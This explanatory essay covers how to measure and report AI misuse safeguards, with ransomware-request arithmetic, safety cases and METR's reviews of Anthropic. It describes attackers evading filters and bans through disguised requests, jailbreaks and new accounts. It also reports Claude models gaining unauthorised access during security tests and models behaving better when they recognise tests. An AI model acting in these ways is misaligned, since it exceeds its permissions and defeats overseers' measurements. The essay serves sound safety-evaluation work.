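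Outsiders can learn more through confidential access. METR, an AI evaluation group, saw withheld examples that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But such access helps only if the auditors can ask for the missing figure. Facebook's experience shows two ways a review can fall short.

In 2019, Facebook gave a group of outside experts confidential details of how it sampled and labelled violations. According to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019), the group found Facebook's metrics reasonable and its accuracy checks well designed "if executed as described". The group also compared prevalence with crime statistics and recommended further metrics like those police use, which include estimates of crimes they never learned about. An estimate of the violations Facebook never learned about would have helped readers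 judge recall. Facebook added counts of appeals and restored posts, and rejected a few of the group's 15 recommendations as unfeasible.

The accounting firm EY later examined Facebook's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that they were fairly stated "based on the specified Criteria" (Meta, *Report of Management on the Internal Controls*, 2022). This is useful evidence that Meta followed its own definitions, but it doesn't show that those definitions measure what readers care about. An auditor could certify a 97% proactive rate as correct even if the company missed 95% of all hate speech.

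### A reporting table

A company could avoid these problems by reporting the following, filled in here for the invented pipeline. If it has to keep the recall and enforcement rows confidential, it can still publish the others.

| What to report | Invented pipeline | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection recall, out of all real violations | 980 / 1,000 = 98% | Judging detection only by the content that the company acted on |
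| Enforcement reliability, out of all correctly flagged violations, with a deadline | 539 / 980 = 55% | Treating an alert or high uptime as prevention |
| End-to-end prevention rate, out of all real violations | 539 / 1,000 = 54% | Taking the stronger stage for the whole pipeline |
| Leaks per million messages | 46 | Crediting the safeguards when violations are simply rare |
| How testers chose the cases, and results for each type | Openly worded and disguised requests, listed separately | Relying on an easy test set |
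| Who decided which cases were violations, and how | Reviewers who didn't see the monitor's verdicts | Using a metric that cannot fail |

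## Whether stage measurements can yield an estimate of risk

A pipeline that prevents 90% of violations lets through 200 a year if users attempt 2,000, and one a year if they attempt 10. Besides stage scores, an estimate of risk requires the number of attempts and the consequences of a violation that gets through. These two inputs are usually much less certain than the scores.

### Building the estimate

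A company might want to know how often its chatbot will help someone write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The company first defines the harm narrowly enough to count, for example as a user receiving working ransomware code. It also decides what counts as one attempt. If each request counts, a user who rewords a request ten times makes ten attempts. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often an AI agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the consequences are, as nuclear engineers do. A single average would give an attack on a home computer the same weight as one on a hospital, so the company should count them separately if it can.

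The next step is to draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with an attempt and branches at each stage. This one branches twice, on whether the detector flags the request and on whether the block works in time.

Then the company estimates how many attempts to expect. It can start from the requests it already flags and correct for those it misses, but a new product or a newly public jailbreak can change the number of attempts within days. Suppose its best guess is 2,000 a year, with a plausible range of 400 to 10,000.

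Each stage needs a test on the cases that reach it. The detector flags 190 of 200 ransomware requests. The testers pick 60 of those 190 at random and run them through the live blocking system, which stops 57 in time. If they had picked the 60 most obvious requests, the enforcement figure would probably be too high. Both stages score 95%, so the layer stops about 90% of ransomware requests (0.95 × 0.95) and lets 9.75% through.

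| Branch | Calculation | Attempts per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector misses the request | 2,000 × 0.05 | 100 |
| The detector flags it, but the block fails or comes too late | 2,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 95 |
| The detector flags it and the block works | 2,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 1,805 |

The estimate is therefore 195 leaks a year. If 5% of leaks lead to a real attack, that is about 10 attacks a year, but the 5% is another guess.

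Testing enforcement on flagged requests already accounts for dependence between detection and enforcement. A second layer that misses 20% of requests would leave anywhere from 0 to 195 leaks, depending on how much its misses overlap with the first layer's.

Finally, the company checks the result with seeded tests. It plants 100 harmless stand-ins for ransomware requests in live traffic and counts how many the pipeline stops. The stage scores predict about 90, but given chance variation in both sets of tests, any count from about 82 to 98 would be consistent with that prediction. If the pipeline stops only 75, the stage tests are missing a problem, such as a product that bypasses the filter.

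Such faults can last a long time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively revised its risk rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In the ransomware example, a one-month detector outage would lower the year's prevention rate from 90% to 83%, assuming steady traffic and no other safeguard.

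### Where the uncertainty comes from

The 90% comes from small tests, and another 200 requests would have given a slightly different answer. A simulation can estimate this variation by treating the two observed rates as true and repeating both tests. Each repetition makes 200 random draws for detection and 60 for enforcement, each with a 95% chance of success, and multiplies the two resulting rates. Over 100,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the products run from about 84% to 96%.

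A formula gives nearly the same interval and shows how much each stage contributes. For a success rate p measured on n cases, the relative variance is about:

(1 − p) / (n × p)

This is 0.00026 for detection and 0.00088 for enforcement. Enforcement therefore contributes about 77% of the variance, even though both stages scored 95%, because the testers tried it on only 60 cases. Extra tests do the most good there:

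| Detection cases | Enforcement cases | 95% interval for prevention | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 60 | 84.3% to 96.2% | 11.9 points |
| 330 | 60 | 84.6% to 95.9% | 11.4 points |
| 200 | 190 | 86.1% to 94.4% | 8.2 points |

The second and third rows both add 130 cases and assume that each stage keeps scoring 95%.

This kind of simulation understates uncertainty when a test has no failures. If the block had stopped 60 out of 60, every simulated enforcement test would also score 100%, so the result would include no uncertainty about enforcement. A safer version treats every possible rate as equally likely before the test, then draws rates according to how well they fit the test results (a beta distribution). For the original figures, it gives an interval of about 81% to 94%.

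The number of attempts adds far more uncertainty than either stage. If each repetition also draws a number of attempts, centred on 2,000 and falling between 400 and 10,000 in 95% of draws, the interval for yearly leaks runs from about 35 to 1,100. Knowing the number of attempts exactly would narrow this interval to about 80 to 320, while measuring the pipeline perfectly would narrow it only to about 39 to 975.

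None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the test requests were easier than real ones. If they were, more tests of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

### No failures in 300 trials

A safeguard that stops 300 attacks out of 300 can still have a leak rate near 1%. If each attack has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is unlikely but possible, and lower leak rates fit the result more easily:

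| True leak rate | Chance of no leaks in 300 trials |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The 3/n limit used earlier comes from solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, where q is the leak rate at which n trials would produce no leaks only 5% of the time. For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. A single leak would raise it to about 1.6%.

High reliability therefore takes a lot of testing to establish. The Princeton researchers expect that agents acting alone in critical infrastructure will need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. By the same rule, demonstrating that reliability would take about 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure.

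The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 attacks are 30 ideas with ten wordings each, and every wording of an idea gets the same result, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

### When users try again

With a leak rate q of 9.75%, a user who makes ten independent tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9025¹⁰). Sending the same message ten times may not help, because a filter that always gives the same message the same verdict will block every copy if it blocks the first.

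Bans limit the number of tries. Let b be the chance that a blocked try leads to a ban before the next one. On each try, the user succeeds with probability q, or gets blocked but keeps the account with probability (1 − q)(1 − b) and is back where they started. If P is the chance of ever succeeding before a ban:

P = q + (1 − q)(1 − b)P

Solving for P gives:

P = q / (q + (1 − q)b)

When b is 0.2, P is about 35%. It falls to 18% when b is 0.5 and rises to 68% when b is 0.05. Speed also matters, because a ban that takes a week won't stop a user who makes all ten tries in an afternoon.

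New accounts undo much of the benefit of bans. If banned users return half the time, b in effect falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the attacker's chance of success rises to 52%. Attackers can also learn from being blocked. The last two rows below assume that users learn enough from each block to raise the leak rate by two percentage points.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| Ten tries, no bans | 64% |
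| Ten tries, b = 0.2 | 34% |
| Tries until a ban, b = 0.2 | 35% |
| The same, with three accounts in turn | 73% |
| Ten tries, no bans, learning from blocks | 88% |
| Ten tries, b = 0.2, learning from blocks | 43% |

A company that wants to estimate risk per user therefore has to measure how often banned users return, how quickly attackers improve, and b. A test that sends each attack once measures none of these.

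### A safety case based on effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of causing the harm or, if it is, that safeguards keep the risk low enough. Stage measurements belong in the second kind.

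*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for an invented developer. It follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, and several of its authors work at the institute. The developer states which people and harms the safeguards must address, describes the safeguards, tests them, keeps assessing them after release, and argues from the evidence that the risk is acceptable.

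Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. A red team, people paid to attack the system, works through a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the route to harm. The developer plots the hours each member spends against the number of requests the AI fulfils. The red team retries and learns as it works, so the result reflects both and doesn't treat each attempt as independent.

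Bans are tested separately because constantly banning the red team would slow its search for weaknesses. In the main test, the system tells the red team when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal methods the second team can't use.

The same conversion works for the ransomware figures. With a leak rate of 9.75%, an attacker needs about 10.3 tries per success, and 9.3 of those are blocked. If a fifth of blocks lead to a ban (b = 0.2), that means about 1.9 bans. At half an hour per try and four hours per new account, each successful request takes about 12.5 hours, including 7.4 hours spent replacing banned accounts. One universal jailbreak could reduce the time per successful request to a few minutes.

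#### From hours to harm

To turn effort into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

Risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Here an attempt is a whole project that takes a person with little expertise more than two weeks, not a single request. The average is over how long different people would persist. The developer calculates this risk both with the safeguarded AI and without any AI. The difference is the uplift, or the risk that the AI adds.

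The calculation treats the safeguards as a delay. Suppose a project needs 50 answers and someone with an unprotected model could use two a day, finishing in 25 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the same person needs 85. Suppose also that people who finish have a 10% chance of success, that nobody succeeds sooner, and that 40% of people would keep going for 25 days but only 5% for 85. The expected number of successes per 100 projects then falls from 4 to 0.5.

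The model can also help set a deadline for repairs. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because each project takes time. The hypothetical developer promises to fix such problems or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. A one-month deadline would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days or a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

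They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, such as a fixed number of attempts each year, and they suggest choosing values that overstate the risk. But if a developer overstates the risk at every step, the model may raise so many false alarms that people stop taking it seriously.

### Forecasting violations from past conversations

A developer can estimate how often common violations occur instead of asking experts to guess. OpenAI does this through deployment simulation, in which a new model rewrites the answers in past ChatGPT conversations. This method produced the forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol.

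To check the method, OpenAI had the older GPT-5.5 rewrite answers in its own past conversations, then compared violation rates in the rewritten answers with those in the originals. The median error was a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the true harassment rate between about 7 and 10 per 100,000. The largest errors were mostly in the rarer categories.

This checks how well the simulation reproduces a known period, not how well it predicts a new one. Users may behave differently with a new model, and the traffic may change for other reasons. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

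Simulated rates of rare violations are hard to check against real traffic because small counts vary more by chance. Under OpenAI's formula for random error, the two rates could differ by a factor of about 1.26 through chance alone if the simulation and the real traffic each contain 100 violations of a given type, and by a factor of about 2.1 if each contains 10. OpenAI would need about 100 million turns to find 10 examples of a violation that occurs once in 10 million turns.

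OpenAI is more cautious in reporting changes between two models than in reporting absolute rates. It simulates both models and compares the simulations, so that errors common to both partly cancel. Only two changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient test (a significance level of 0.1, with no correction for testing several categories), so one of these changes could still be due to chance.

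The forecasts cover only the model, so they can estimate how many violations reach a filter but not how many get past it. They also exclude conversations with images, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A careful attacker might well opt out in this way, so the method suits ordinary violations better than planned attacks.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which people or programs search for bad behaviour.

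### The case against a risk figure

Sceptics argue that for the worst harms, the multiplication produces a number that nobody should trust. Their objection has three parts.

The 9.75% leak rate comes from requests that testers wrote before the pipeline went into use. Once attackers find a disguise that works, they will use it for most of their requests, and that rate will no longer apply. The ban calculation has the same weakness because its result depends on how fast people learn, which is hard to know in advance.

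Severe harms are too rare for counting them to give a reliable estimate of risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar severity.

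Four incidents in 481 million transcripts do not give a usable rate, because the incidents were not independent. One outside partner had built all the tests involved, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Most of the transcripts had little to do with that fault, and the next incident could have a different cause.

The other inputs to a risk estimate are often guesses. In Clymer and colleagues' model, experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage from each success and how long people would keep trying. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of five, measuring detection recall to within two percentage points hardly improves the risk estimate. For the most extreme harms, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step on a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence, and they decline to put a probability on the result.

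These problems are worse when the threat comes from the AI itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Training may have taught models only to do well on the tests, and it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

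Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, into eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". Another is that monitoring and other measures are "likely" to limit the harm from some less pervasive kinds of misalignment. The structure resembles an event tree with probabilities given in words instead of numbers.

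Verbal probabilities such as "unlikely" avoid false precision but are still hard to combine across steps. If "unlikely" means 20% to one reader and 5% to another, three unlikely steps in a row give 0.8% or 0.0125%, a 64-fold difference. The report also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every rate measured in tests would be too optimistic.

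METR examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

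The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In May, METR had reached a similar split verdict on a different threat, AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of a small sample of staff, and its summary counted a missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of what the model could do. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought the models might already have crossed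 the early warning threshold.

These reviews support the sceptics on one point, since reviewers can agree that a risk is low without being able to show that the safeguards make it low. If the conclusion depends mainly on what the models can't do, it will weaken as the models improve, and the developer will then have to rely on the safeguard evidence that METR found lacking.

METR reviewed a broad argument about misalignment, for which nobody has a representative set of test cases. A company that filters ransomware requests can test its filter on real requests and count many of the failures, so METR's review doesn't show that measuring safeguards is useless.

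### What bounds and comparisons can still decide

Defenders of the calculation reply that many decisions don't need an exact estimate of risk. A company choosing between two designs needs to know only which is less risky, and one deciding whether to release a product may need only an upper limit on the risk.

Comparisons cope well with an unknown number of attempts. Suppose faster blocking would raise enforcement reliability in the ransomware example from 95% to 99%. The leak rate would fall from 9.75% to 5.95%:

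| Attempts per year | Leaks now | Leaks with faster blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 39 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 195 | 119 |
| 10,000 | 975 | 595 |

Every row shows a reduction of 39%, so the company can choose the faster block without knowing how many people will attack. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 95% to 99%, it would need about 280 flagged cases for each design, far more than the 60 in the original test.

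Adaptive attackers are a harder problem for comparisons, because they can change which design is better. Suppose the company can afford either the faster block or a new detector, which is slightly worse on ordinary requests but much better on disguised ones:

| Design | Recall on ordinary requests | Leak rate | Recall on disguised requests | Leak rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster block (99% enforcement) | 95% | 6% | 60% | 41% |
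| New detector (95% enforcement) | 93% | 12% | 85% | 19% |

The faster block allows fewer leaks on today's traffic, but the new detector allows fewer if attackers switch to disguises. With these figures, the two break even when about 21% of requests are disguised. The company can't know the future share in advance, but judging whether 21% is plausible is easier than predicting an exact number. A comparison also fails if the change itself affects the number of attempts. If a more capable model came with the faster block and doubled the attempts from 2,000 to 4,000, leaks would rise from 195 to 238 despite the better pipeline.

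An upper limit is enough when the tolerable number of leaks is fairly high. In the ransomware example, multiplying the highest leak rate in the interval, 16%, by the highest estimate of attempts gives an upper limit of 1,600 leaks a year. A company might accept that number for a minor violation such as mild insults, but for ransomware it would probably want a better pipeline even if the true number were much lower.

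For a catastrophe, the same arithmetic rarely gives a limit low enough to be reassuring. If there are 20 serious attempts a year, a safeguard had no leaks in 300 trials, and a leak has a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the 1% limit on the leak rate gives at most 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 expected disasters a year, or one every 50 years. To lower that limit to one in 10,000 years through testing alone, the developer would need about 60,000 independent trials without a leak, on attacks at least as good as the real ones. Otherwise it needs other evidence that the risk is 200 times lower than the limit, for example that the model can't provide the decisive help or that other barriers would stop the attacker after a leak.
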